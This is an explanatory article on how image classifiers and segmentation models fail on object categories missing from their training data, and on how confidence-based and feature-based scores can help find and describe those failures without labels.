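# Finding and describing where vision models fail on object categories missing from their training data

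## What are failure regions and unseen categories?

Computer vision models learn to recognise objects from large collections of example images. A model often fails on *unseen categories*, the kinds of object that have no examples in its training data. These errors usually cluster in groups of similar images. For example, a classifier that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers may do well on new images of terriers but miss most Dalmatians. A *failure region* is a group of images that share a recognisable property and on which the model does much worse than average. Papers also call this an error slice, blind spot or failure mode.

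Such regions can cause harm. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin-lesion classifiers, which do noticeably worse on darker skin because their training images contain too little of it. A driving system has a similar problem with animals or vehicles that are missing from its training images.

### What the models output

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. In most deep networks the last step is a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes, as Bendale and Boult (2015) explain in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and the size of that probability is the usual measure of the model's *confidence*. *Entropy* uses the whole list of N probabilities instead of only the top one:

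$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.39 (using natural logarithms), while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 1.09, just under the maximum of 1.10. Neither formula uses the true label, so both can be computed on unlabelled images, but neither measures whether a prediction is correct.

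A segmentation model classifies every pixel in an image, producing a map of classes such as "road" or "person". Confidence and entropy can therefore be computed for each pixel too.

Before its last step, a network has condensed the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called the image's *embedding*. An embedding can be treated as a point in space, where pictures that the network processes in similar ways lie near each other. A *shared image-text space* also holds sentences. CLIP, the best-known model of this type, has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training moves a picture and its own caption closer together than mismatched pairs. A program can then find the sentence nearest to a group of photographs. However, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, measured a roughly constant gap between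 the region containing the images and the region containing the sentences. Similarity is therefore better for ranking sentences against one another than as an absolute score.

### How bad, and how coherent?

Zhang and colleagues define a failure region by error rates. Let X be the whole test set, S a group of images within it, and e(·) the share of images that the model gets wrong. S qualifies if

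$$e(S) \gg e(X)$$

Suppose a test set has 900 images of familiar subtypes, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 100 images of an unseen subtype, which it gets right 20% of the time. The model gets 855 plus 20 images right, or 87.5% overall. That average looks decent, but the error rate on the unseen subtype, e(S), is 80%, compared with 12.5% on the whole test set, e(X). The unseen subtype makes up a tenth of the images but accounts for 80 of the 125 mistakes.

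A failure region lowers the average even less when it is rare. With 10 images of the unseen subtype instead of 100, and the same two accuracies, the overall figure rises to 94.2%. With none, it is 95%, and the test doesn't reveal the weakness. This last case is probably the normal one, since Zhang and colleagues argue that a test set often covers only a small percentage of the failures a model will have in use.

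Real accuracy figures can be similar to the invented ones. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) examined an animal classifier that was right on 81.96% of its fox pictures. Its accuracy fell to 47.83% for foxes standing in dry grass and 35.29% for foxes in a zoo with something white in view.

The sign ≫ doesn't specify how much worse counts as "much worse". *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the standard reading, in which the group's mean error must exceed the overall mean by more than a chosen threshold. The choice of baseline also matters when the group is large. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares the group with the rest of the data, not the whole. The two baselines give similar gaps in the example above, 75 points against the rest and 67.5 against the whole. But if the unseen subtype made up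 half of the 1,000 images, its errors would raise the overall error rate, and the gap against the whole would shrink to 37.5 points while the gap against the rest stayed at 75.

A failure region needs more than a high error rate. Plumb and colleagues also require it to be coherent, meaning that one human-understandable concept unites its images. This rules out a random handful of a model's mistakes, which has an error rate of 100% but nothing in common. They also warn against returning only the errors that share a concept. If a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a search method that returns only the missed 10% would make it look as if the model fails on every such picture. The region must therefore include all the images with the shared property, even those the model got right.

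### Four situations that go by the name "unseen"

Papers use "unseen", "unknown" and "novel" for at least four situations. These situations differ in whether the model had a correct answer available, and therefore in what counts as an error.

A *new class* is one that is not among the labels a model can output. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) describes a network that learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and is then given a 2. Neither label is right, but softmax divides all the probability between them, so the network still outputs one. Bendale and Boult show a picture of rocks that a network labelled as a baseball, and a fish from outside its classes that it labelled as a hammerhead shark. Accuracy on a new class is a poor measure because it is always zero when the model cannot output the correct label. Researchers can count every assigned label as an error, or they can change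 the task and let the model reject the image. The second option is *open-set recognition*, in which accepting an image of an unknown class counts as an error.

A *new subtype* does have a right answer, because it belongs to a class on the model's list, and an error is an ordinary wrong label. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests this case with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It merges similar ImageNet classes into broader ones, randomly divides the original classes within each broad class into two sets, trains models on one set and tests them on the other. For example, it might test whether a model whose training dogs were all poodles and terriers still labels a Dalmatian "dog". Accuracy dropped by more than 30% in most cases. People who sorted the same kinds of picture into two unnamed groups lost only a little accuracy, so the pictures were not hopelessly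 ambiguous.

Whether a photograph shows a new class or a new subtype depends on the label list, not on the photograph. *SmoothOperator* (2026) follows a benchmark whose classes are bird species, with 100 species used for training and the others held back. A photograph of a held-back species therefore shows a new class. If the only labels were "bird" and "fish", the same photograph would show a new subtype, and "bird" would be correct.

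New subtypes of a known category fit awkwardly into the field's standard vocabulary. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) separates *semantic shift*, where the categories are new, from *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the meaning of the labels does not. By that definition, a new subtype is a covariate shift, like image noise, even though a Dalmatian is a different kind of dog from a poodle.

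An unfamiliar object can also appear within a larger scene, which is mostly a problem for segmentation. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) collects 100 street pictures containing 26 types of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, that fit none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, the dataset behind most driving models. None of those classes is correct for the object's pixels, though the road around it can still be labelled correctly. Some of these objects cover 0.5% of the picture, so a model could get 99.5% of the pixels right and still label the object as road. Scoring therefore has to focus on the object. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* takes an anomaly score for each pixel and measures how well it separates the object from its surroundings. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for 3D driving data, annotates unknown obstacles as a twentieth class called "outlier", which gives them a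 correct label outside the 19 known classes.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar objects is fuzzy. Chan and colleagues do not count a car in a new colour as an anomaly, but they concede that nobody can say exactly what separates cars from vans or rickshaws. The older LostAndFound dataset labels children as anomalies, although they appear in the Cityscapes training images.

Finally, the properties may all be familiar and only their combination new. Zhang and colleagues trained a shape classifier on only orange triangles and green squares, so a green triangle is a new combination. The correct answer is still "triangle", and "square" is an error. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, require their models to name both properties, such as colour and shape, for pairs that never occurred together in training. They average the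 accuracy over the two properties, so a model that gets the shape right and the colour wrong receives half credit.

Missing combinations are hard to avoid because just a hundred nouns and a hundred adjectives make 10,000 pairs. Even LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a melted apple. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and DINO, two widely used pretrained image models, handled new pairs better than chance but imperfectly. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero and Barbiero, 2025) still lists the problem as a key open challenge. The strongest models of 2026 also have visual weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traced 73% of wrong answers from 18 models to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects,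 though its benchmark does not specifically test unseen categories.

### Low-confidence errors and confident errors

Some wrong predictions come with a warning and others do not. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the label "known unknowns" for errors that a model makes with low confidence and "unknown unknowns" for those it makes with high confidence. A plainer name for an unknown unknown is a *confident error*. Their example is a classifier whose training set held black dogs, and white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in that data, so the classifier can end up relying on colour, and a white dog comes out as a cat with high confidence. (Whether white dogs are a new subtype or a new combination is largely a matter of taste. The classifier fails either way.)

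Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of images from new classes produce low-confidence errors, even though none of the model's labels fit. Chan and colleagues likewise describe how segmentation networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar objects.

This matters a great deal when nobody has labelled the images. People often start by sorting them by confidence into a *hard set*, where the model probably does badly, and an *easy set*, where it probably does well. If the model made 60 of its 80 mistakes on the unseen subtype above with high confidence, those 60 would go into the easy set. The hard set would contain the other 20, along with any familiar images that the model classified correctly but with low confidence. However, Lakkaraju and colleagues assume, based on earlier observations, that confident errors caused by gaps in the training data cluster together, as all the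 white dogs do, so that finding one makes the next easier to find.

### Detecting, finding and describing

Detecting a bad prediction means judging a single image, for example by flagging it when its highest softmax probability falls below a cutoff. Much of this work is called *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. That differs slightly from deciding whether the prediction is wrong. A model can correctly label a Dalmatian as a dog even if its training data had no Dalmatians, and it can mistake a blurred poodle for a cat even if it was trained on poodles. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) similarly distinguishes whether an image shows a new category from whether the model is uncertain about it.

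Finding a region means working out which failures belong together. A detector could flag all 80 missed images one at a time, mixed in with the 45 ordinary mistakes, and a developer would still not know that most of the flagged images showed the same breed.

Describing a failure region means writing a sentence that states the property its images share. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call the task of choosing such sentences *language-based error explainability*. They contrast it with methods that highlight the pixels behind one failure, because it aims to cover a whole set of images. Even within a single image, a method can detect an object without naming it. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) criticizes existing methods for outlining unknown objects in driving scenes without giving them meaningful labels, and uses CLIP's shared image-text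 space to name them.

A description can fit every image in a group of failures without explaining why the model fails on them. For example, "dogs on grass" may accurately describe a group of misclassified Dalmatians, but collecting more pictures of dogs on grass will not fix the errors. Konforti and colleagues therefore treat finding a coherent group and explaining its cause as two separate challenges.

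### From hand-made error analysis to automatic discovery

The oldest method is to look through a model's mistakes for what they have in common. Researchers still did this for ImageNet in the 2020s, sometimes with crowdworkers to label visual features, as Rezaei and colleagues recount. In 2016 Lakkaraju and colleagues presented what they believed was the first algorithm for discovering high-confidence errors, which grouped similar images and then used a limited number of human checks on the most promising groups. From about 2019, *slice discovery methods* automated the search, usually on data whose correct labels were known: GEORGE (2020) clustered the tested model's own embeddings within each class, and Spotlight (2021) looked for dense patches of high error. These methods returned groups of images without describing them. Domino (2022) clustered images in CLIP's embedding space, where it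 could retrieve a sentence for each cluster. The clusters were often incoherent, however, and *FailureAtlas* (2025), which extends the search to image generators, describes later methods that instead tag the images first and then group them by tag. Rezaei and colleagues use this approach. Csurka and colleagues still clustered images but removed the need for labels by using the model's confidence to pick out the hard ones, and they extended the approach from classification to segmentation.

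## Why are errors on unseen categories predictable?

A model's mistakes on unfamiliar objects follow a pattern, and a developer who knows the training data and the label list can guess part of it before running a test. If the mistakes were random, they would form no failure regions for a search to find and describe. Four mechanisms produce the pattern: a closed list of answers, shortcuts in the training data, features the model never needed to learn in training, and weak responses to unfamiliar input.

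### How far accuracy falls on new subtypes

BREEDS measures how much worse models do on subtypes missing from their training data. Santurkar and colleagues built it from WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that organises ImageNet's classes. They rearranged the hierarchy by hand because WordNet often groups things that look nothing alike (umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings"). They then made four tasks with different numbers of broad classes. Living-17, for example, has 17 broad classes of living thing with four subtypes each, two for training and two for testing. In the fox class, models train on grey and Arctic foxes and are tested on red and kit foxes.

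The table gives results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The last column shows accuracy on unseen subtypes after the researchers refitted the network's final layer on labelled images of those subtypes.

| Task | Familiar subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen subtypes, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
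| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The human baseline used a simpler task, in which crowdworkers saw 20 training images from each of two groups and then sorted 12 new ones. On Living-17 and Entity-30, the difference in their performance between familiar and unseen subtypes was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network, DenseNet-121, beat the crowdworkers on familiar subtypes but did worse than them on unseen ones.

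Accuracy drops more when the unseen subtypes are farther from the familiar ones. When Santurkar and colleagues chose test subtypes from distant branches of the hierarchy, accuracy fell further than with a random split. Common remedies, such as training on noisy or partly erased images, raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

These networks date from 2020 or earlier. The more accurate ones also kept a larger share of their accuracy on unseen subtypes, so newer models should do better. They are hard to test fairly, though, because a model pretrained on a huge image collection may already have been trained on images of the "unseen" breeds. To avoid this in a related test on new classes, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, trained all their networks from scratch.

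### A closed list forces a choice

A standard classifier can only output labels from its training classes, so it gives an object from a new class one of those labels, often that of a similar-looking class. Bendale and Boult took a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet's 2012 competition and tested it on pictures from about 360 classes that the organisers had used in 2010 and then dropped. The network labelled a picture of a subway train "streetcar", with a softmax probability of 0.52.

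OpenMax adds "unknown" to the list of possible answers. It moves probability to this answer when an image's class scores differ a lot from the average scores of the predicted class. This didn't help with an image of a subway train, which OpenMax classified as "streetcar" with a probability of 0.64.

The failure makes sense because classes that share visual features get similar scores. A picture of a hammerhead shark also gets high scores for great white sharks, whales and large fish, and low scores for birds and baseballs. A fish that is missing from the training classes but has the same features will produce much the same scores. Bendale and Boult therefore expect OpenMax to miss new classes that are close variants of known ones.

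What counts as a look-alike depends on the model's features, which don't always match human judgment. A developer could have guessed from the label list alone that the network would label the subway train "streetcar", but probably not that it would label the rocks "baseball".

Lang and colleagues studied resemblance on a larger scale. In one of their two benchmarks, networks are trained on 745 bird species and then tested on new species at seven distances on the tree of life. The closest belong to the same genus as a training species, while at the longest distance the picture doesn't show an animal. Close relatives are the hardest to recognise as new. A model tends to confuse them with familiar categories at high confidence, which Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap".

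If shared features cause these errors, a network that relies less on them should make fewer. Lang and colleagues tested this by training networks to avoid features that reveal broader groups such as genus or family. This improved *AUROC* for detecting closely related new species by at most 2% in relative terms. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random new image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The small gain suggests that shared features are hard to remove, or that they are only part of the problem. The benchmark supports the look-alike account only indirectly, because it measures whether a detector can flag a new species, not which familiar label the species gets.

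For a new subtype, resemblance can be helpful, because the look-alike may carry the right label. If a Dalmatian resembles the training terriers, the model labels it "dog" and is correct. Trouble starts when the subtype looks more like another class than like its own. The subtype lists in BREEDS show how one might predict this. In Non-living-26, the training cars are racing cars and Model Ts, the training buses are trolleybuses and minibuses, and the test cars are police vans and ambulances. An ambulance looks more like a minibus than like a Model T, so "bus" is the error to expect. (This is a guess from the lists, not a measured result.)

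### Shortcuts that worked in training

Training favours any feature that separates the classes, even one that has little to do with what the objects are. In the white-dog example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, colour alone is enough to classify every training image correctly. The model could also use nose shape, whiskers and eye shape, which would still work on a white dog, but nothing in training pushes it to do so. It may therefore learn a rule like "black means dog, anything else means cat".

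Under that rule, the model labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence because the dog's colour is typical of the cats in the training data. The model would have low confidence on animals of an in-between colour, such as a dark grey cat, even if a person could identify them easily.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested this on 25,000 real images of cats and dogs. They split the images in half and kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. They took the test images that a simple model had labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65 and grouped them by appearance and confidence. Groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs contained many confident errors, while a group of white cats contained few.

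The errors were also concentrated in particular groups. Across this dataset and three text datasets, the entropy of their distribution across groups was 32% to 37% lower than under random grouping. This is fairly direct evidence that such errors form regions. However, the researchers had created the gaps in the training data deliberately, at least for the images, and gaps that arise by accident may be less clear-cut.

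A developer can look for shortcuts in advance by checking which incidental properties correlate with the labels in the training data. Each of these properties predicts errors in more than one class. If the training dogs are black and the cats are not, a model that relies on colour should classify black cats as dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not look for this error because they searched only among images the model had labelled "cat". But a large dataset contains many such correlations, and a developer can't tell from the data alone which ones the model relies on.

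### Features that training never needed

A model that uses a shortcut relies on the wrong feature even though useful ones are available, but a network can also lack the useful feature. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. To separate these classes, a network has to tell animals from vehicles, but it doesn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the features it computed overlapped heavily with those for cats.

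The overlap defeats detectors that look for unusual features. Li and colleagues used one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the nearest known class:

$$D(x) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Here z is the image's embedding, μ_c is the average embedding of the training images in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of embeddings within the known classes. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to differences in directions where images from those classes vary a lot. If the network had learned what makes dogs distinctive, D would be large for dogs and the AUROC would be close to 1. The actual AUROC was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

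A better distance formula can't solve this, because the information that separates dogs from cats is largely missing from z. Confidence doesn't solve it either, because the network computes its class probabilities from the same z. Li and colleagues found partial overlap even in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The three-class network is an extreme case, though. A network with more classes has to learn more features, and the BREEDS results suggest that many of them carry over to unseen subtypes. When Santurkar and colleagues refitted only the last layer, leaving the earlier features unchanged, accuracy on Living-17's unseen subtypes rose from 58.2% to 86.0%. This recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy, and the same step recovered three quarters on Non-living-26. Most of the useful features were therefore already there, and the errors came mainly from how the last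 layer combined them.

This is consistent with the dog experiment because the two tasks require different distinctions. The refitted layer only has to separate unseen dogs from wolves and foxes, which the network had already learned to do with other subtypes. A detector of new subtypes has to separate unseen dogs from familiar dogs, and training a network to give all breeds the same label does little to encourage features that distinguish them.

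The list of training classes gives a clue about where to look for errors. If no two classes differ mainly in some property, the network had little need to learn that property during training. When a new category differs from a known class mainly in that property, the detector will probably fail to distinguish them and give the new category the known class's label.

### When familiar features are missing

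Many unfamiliar objects don't resemble any one class closely, and the network responds to them only weakly. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, wanted to explain why a simple detector of new classes works so well. The detector uses *logits*, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A network computes the logit of class k as a weighted sum of its features:

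$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j$$

Here z_j is the strength of feature j in the image, and the weight w_kj sets how much that feature counts toward the logit for class k. The detector flags the image as new if the largest logit is low. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, the largest logit is low mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network has detected anything new.

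Dietterich and Guyer found some evidence by counting active features. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and tested it on all ten. About 10 features exceeded an activation of 1 for images of known classes, compared with about 6 for images of new ones.

They then examined which features were missing. They trained another classifier on eight classes, including dogs, bicycles and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, motorbikes and buses. They blurred the object in each test image of a familiar class and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, the feature depended at least partly on the object.

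This let them sort the features by their effect on the score. Some features, such as one that might respond to a dog's snout, become active when the object is visible and raise the logit of its class. Others become active when something expected is missing and lower the logit. The hypothesis predicts that these two kinds account for most of the drop on new classes.

In the new-class picture with the lowest maximum logit, the object-dependent features lowered the score by about 7.5 points compared with typical familiar images. Snout-type features accounted for 6.2 of those points, and missing-part features for another 1.1. Across all 857 new-class pictures, snout-type features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. These results strongly support the hypothesis in this network, but the blur left object outlines intact, so the test could miss features that respond only to outlines.

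A low score reveals little about the object. A bus and a sofa may both score low because neither has a snout or wings, so the score doesn't distinguish them. An object that does have the familiar parts, such as a cat shown to a dog classifier, can score high even though its category was missing from the training data.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Weak features also affect the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as inputs become stranger, a network's predictions move towards the best guess it could make without any information about the image. They call this guess the *optimal constant solution*:

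$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

In this formula, f is an output that stays the same for every image, y_i is the correct label of training image i, and 𝓛 is the training loss, which measures how wrong an output is. For an ordinary classifier, the solution is the share of each class in the training data. With 70% dogs and 30% cats, the best constant output is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". With 17 equally common classes, it is 1/17 for each class, which is the output with the highest possible entropy.

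The explanation starts inside the layers. A typical layer multiplies its input φ(x) by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a simple function σ:

$$\sigma\big(W\varphi(x) + b\big)$$

After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions in feature space that training images occupy. The feature vectors of unfamiliar images point partly in other directions, so they produce weaker outputs. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two features. A familiar image with features (3, 0) produces an output of 3, while an unfamiliar one with features (1, 2.8) produces an output of 1, even though the two vectors are about equally long.

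The signal shrinks further in later layers, until the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what trained networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that inputs outside a narrow set of directions lead to small outputs. Their measurements on real networks suggest that many real unfamiliar images lie outside those directions, though the proof doesn't show this.

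They tested the prediction on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The changes included blur, noise, drawings in place of photographs, and the unseen subtypes in Living-17 and Non-living-26. To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Its score ranged from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). As the score rose, the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant guess generally fell.

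The drift lowers confidence but doesn't make an ordinary classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues showed this with a game in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, a random guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore abstained more often as images became less like its training data. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining wasn't one of the labels it was trained to predict.

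The formula also implies that if the training data are imbalanced, very strange images should tend to get the label of the most common class. In the example with 70% dogs, the network would label an image containing no useful information as a dog, with 70% confidence.

### What the last layer discards

Unfamiliar objects do not always produce weak features. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that images of new classes have smaller features than familiar images in some studies and larger ones in others, and that the typical size also differs between known classes. They propose a second explanation, which extends the familiarity hypothesis to objects with both familiar and unexpected features.

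According to the *attenuation hypothesis*, training a network to tell known classes apart gives many features a last-layer weight close to zero for any one class. A feature for stripes may be important for the "tiger" score but have almost no weight in the "dog" score. If a striped hyena activates the dog features, its stripes do little to lower the dog score, even though the network has detected them.

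In symbols, Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the raw features F with the weighted features for class j:

$$H_j = F \odot W_j$$

The sign ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight, and the results add up to the logit, apart from a constant. The COSTARR paper argues that a good detector needs both H_j, which shows whether the features that matter for the class are present, and F, which still contains the unexpected ones. COSTARR compares both with the average for the predicted class and multiplies the similarity by the scaled logit.

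For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class, so the two groups are hard to separate by logit. Their COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

Larger tests support part of the hypothesis. One used Hiera-H, a modern image network, and NINCO, a collection of pictures from outside the ImageNet classes. The score measures both how well a method labels familiar images and how well it rejects unknown ones, and 1 is perfect. The largest logit alone scored 0.706, while similarity based on the raw features scored 0.809, which suggests that the last layer does discard useful information. But combining raw and weighted features also scored 0.809, and adding the logit raised it only to 0.812. The evidence that both versions of the features are needed is therefore weaker,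 at least on this network.

In the same tests, with softmax confidence as the detector, the score on NINCO rose from 0.664 for ResNet-50 to 0.760 for Hiera-H. Some of that improvement comes from better accuracy on familiar classes. The newer network still accepts many unknown objects. Under the attenuation hypothesis, these are likely to be objects that have most of a known class's usual features, plus other features that the class score ignores.

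### How confident errors survive the drift

Kang and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the common belief that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar input. The drift they describe is a trend in averages, which individual images need not follow. It therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the white dog example and with Bendale and Boult's observation that only a small fraction of images from new classes get low confidence.

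A model might have an average confidence of 0.95 on familiar images and 0.72 on 100 pictures of an unseen subtype. The lower figure could come from an average of 0.55 on 60 of the pictures and 0.97 on the other 40. The model is less confident overall, but it still labels 40 of the pictures with high confidence. If those labels are wrong, the overall average hides confident errors.

A model can also remain confident when an unfamiliar image activates its features less strongly than a familiar one. For example, if a familiar image has logits of 8, 2 and 1, softmax gives the top class a confidence of 99.7%. If an unfamiliar image activates the same features at 60% strength, its logits are 4.8, 1.2 and 0.6, and the confidence is still about 96%. At 25% strength, it is 72%.

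The drift also grows as images become less familiar to the model, and look-alikes are fairly familiar. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, the new-class pictures with the highest scores activated the familiar object features more strongly than the average familiar picture did, so there was no weak response to reveal that these objects were new. The white dog is similar, since its colour lies well inside the range the model associates with cats.

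Kang and colleagues assume that the correct labels stay the same and only the images change, which covers new subtypes but not new classes. Their distance measure is informative only if the compared datasets have a similar mix of labels. Dietterich and Guyer found lower scores on average for new classes, so the trend probably extends to them, but Kang and colleagues' results don't establish that.

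Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a wrong answer, produced stronger features than ordinary images and moved predictions away from the constant guess. In a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved the estimates toward the constant guess, as expected, but adding speckled noise raised the estimates and moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, this shortcut overrode the drift toward the constant guess, and someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted the direction of the error.

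A search that starts from low-confidence images will therefore find odd-looking categories more easily than look-alikes. A picture unlike anything in the training data will often fall into the hard set, but an ambulance that the model mistakes for a minibus may well end up in the easy set.

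## Can a model's own signals reveal its failures without labels?

Without labels, a developer can't count a model's mistakes, but can rank images by a score that tends to differ when the model is wrong. Several such scores work fairly well on familiar kinds of object. They work less well on unseen categories, partly because they measure uncertainty or unusual features rather than errors.

### Scores from a single prediction

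The most common signal is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is simply the model's confidence in the class it predicts:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A low value is suspicious, as is a high entropy. *Energy* skips the probabilities and uses the logits ℓ_k directly:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k \exp(\ell_k / T)$$

The temperature T is usually 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy is roughly minus that logit. A high energy suggests that the prediction may be wrong. The table compares the three scores on invented predictions with three classes.

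| Prediction | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 0.13 | −6.02 |
| Hesitant | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −2.68 |
| Hesitant, larger logits | 12, 11.5, 11 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −12.68 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the last two rows have identical probabilities. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, and it ranks the last prediction as the least suspicious of the three even though the model barely favors any class. If unfamiliar objects produce low logits, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, energy measures unfamiliarity more directly than the other two scores, which measure uncertainty between the classes.

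The Mahalanobis distance is computed from the embedding instead of the output. With a single feature z, it reduces to (z − μ)²/σ², where μ is the class average and σ is the spread. An image 3 units from the average scores 9 if the spread is 1, but only 1 if the spread is 3. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) uses a related score based on the distance between a test image and the training data. Discarding predictions for images far from that data improved accuracy significantly.

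### Disagreement between models

A developer can also train the same network several times from different random starting points and check whether the copies agree. For r networks F₁ to F_r, the score is the share of pairs that give different labels:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{r(r-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[F_i(x) \neq F_j(x)]$$

If four of five networks answer "dog" and one answers "wolf", 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the score is 0.4. The weakness of this method is that all the networks learn from the same data. If every training dog was black, all five may learn to rely on colour and agree that a white dog is a cat.

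Another approach is to compare a model's predictions on an image with its predictions on slightly altered copies. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, such as a small rotation or some blur, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On clean images, a score combining these two measures was worse at finding errors than the maximum softmax probability in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen pretrained layers, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

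They also proved why the extra work adds so little. Let γ be the gap between the two largest logits, and Δ the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

A prediction with a large gap therefore rarely flips, and the gap can be calculated from the original output alone. The altered images could still help detect errors if the logits moved more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap. When Kalita and Singh measured this, the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

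Consistency did help when the confidence had been corrupted. It separated images altered by an attacker from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the maximum softmax probability. (A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.) It also helped with noisy images, but not with other kinds of change. A white dog also makes the model's confidence misleading, but if "cat" scores far above the other labels, a slight rotation probably won't change the label.

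### Is the prediction wrong, or is the object new?

Researchers use the same scores to look for wrong predictions and new kinds of object. A model always mislabels objects from a new class, because it has no correct label to choose, but it can still correctly label a new subtype of a class it knows. ResNet-50 did so for more than half of the unseen-subtype images in Living-17, so if a developer used a perfect detector of unseen subtypes to find errors there, most of its flags would be false alarms.

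In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use separate scores for how familiar an image looks and how confident the model is, and accept a prediction only if each score passes its own cutoff. They evaluated this system on a mix of familiar images and new classes using F1, a score out of 100 that rewards accepting correct predictions and rejecting everything else.

With CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the maximum softmax probability alone scored 67.4 when the new classes resembled the familiar ones, and adding the best second score raised this to 67.7. When the new images were very different, such as handwritten digits or textures, the best second score raised the result from 57.0 to 59.2. A second score therefore helps least with new classes that resemble familiar ones, which cause many of the errors on unseen categories.

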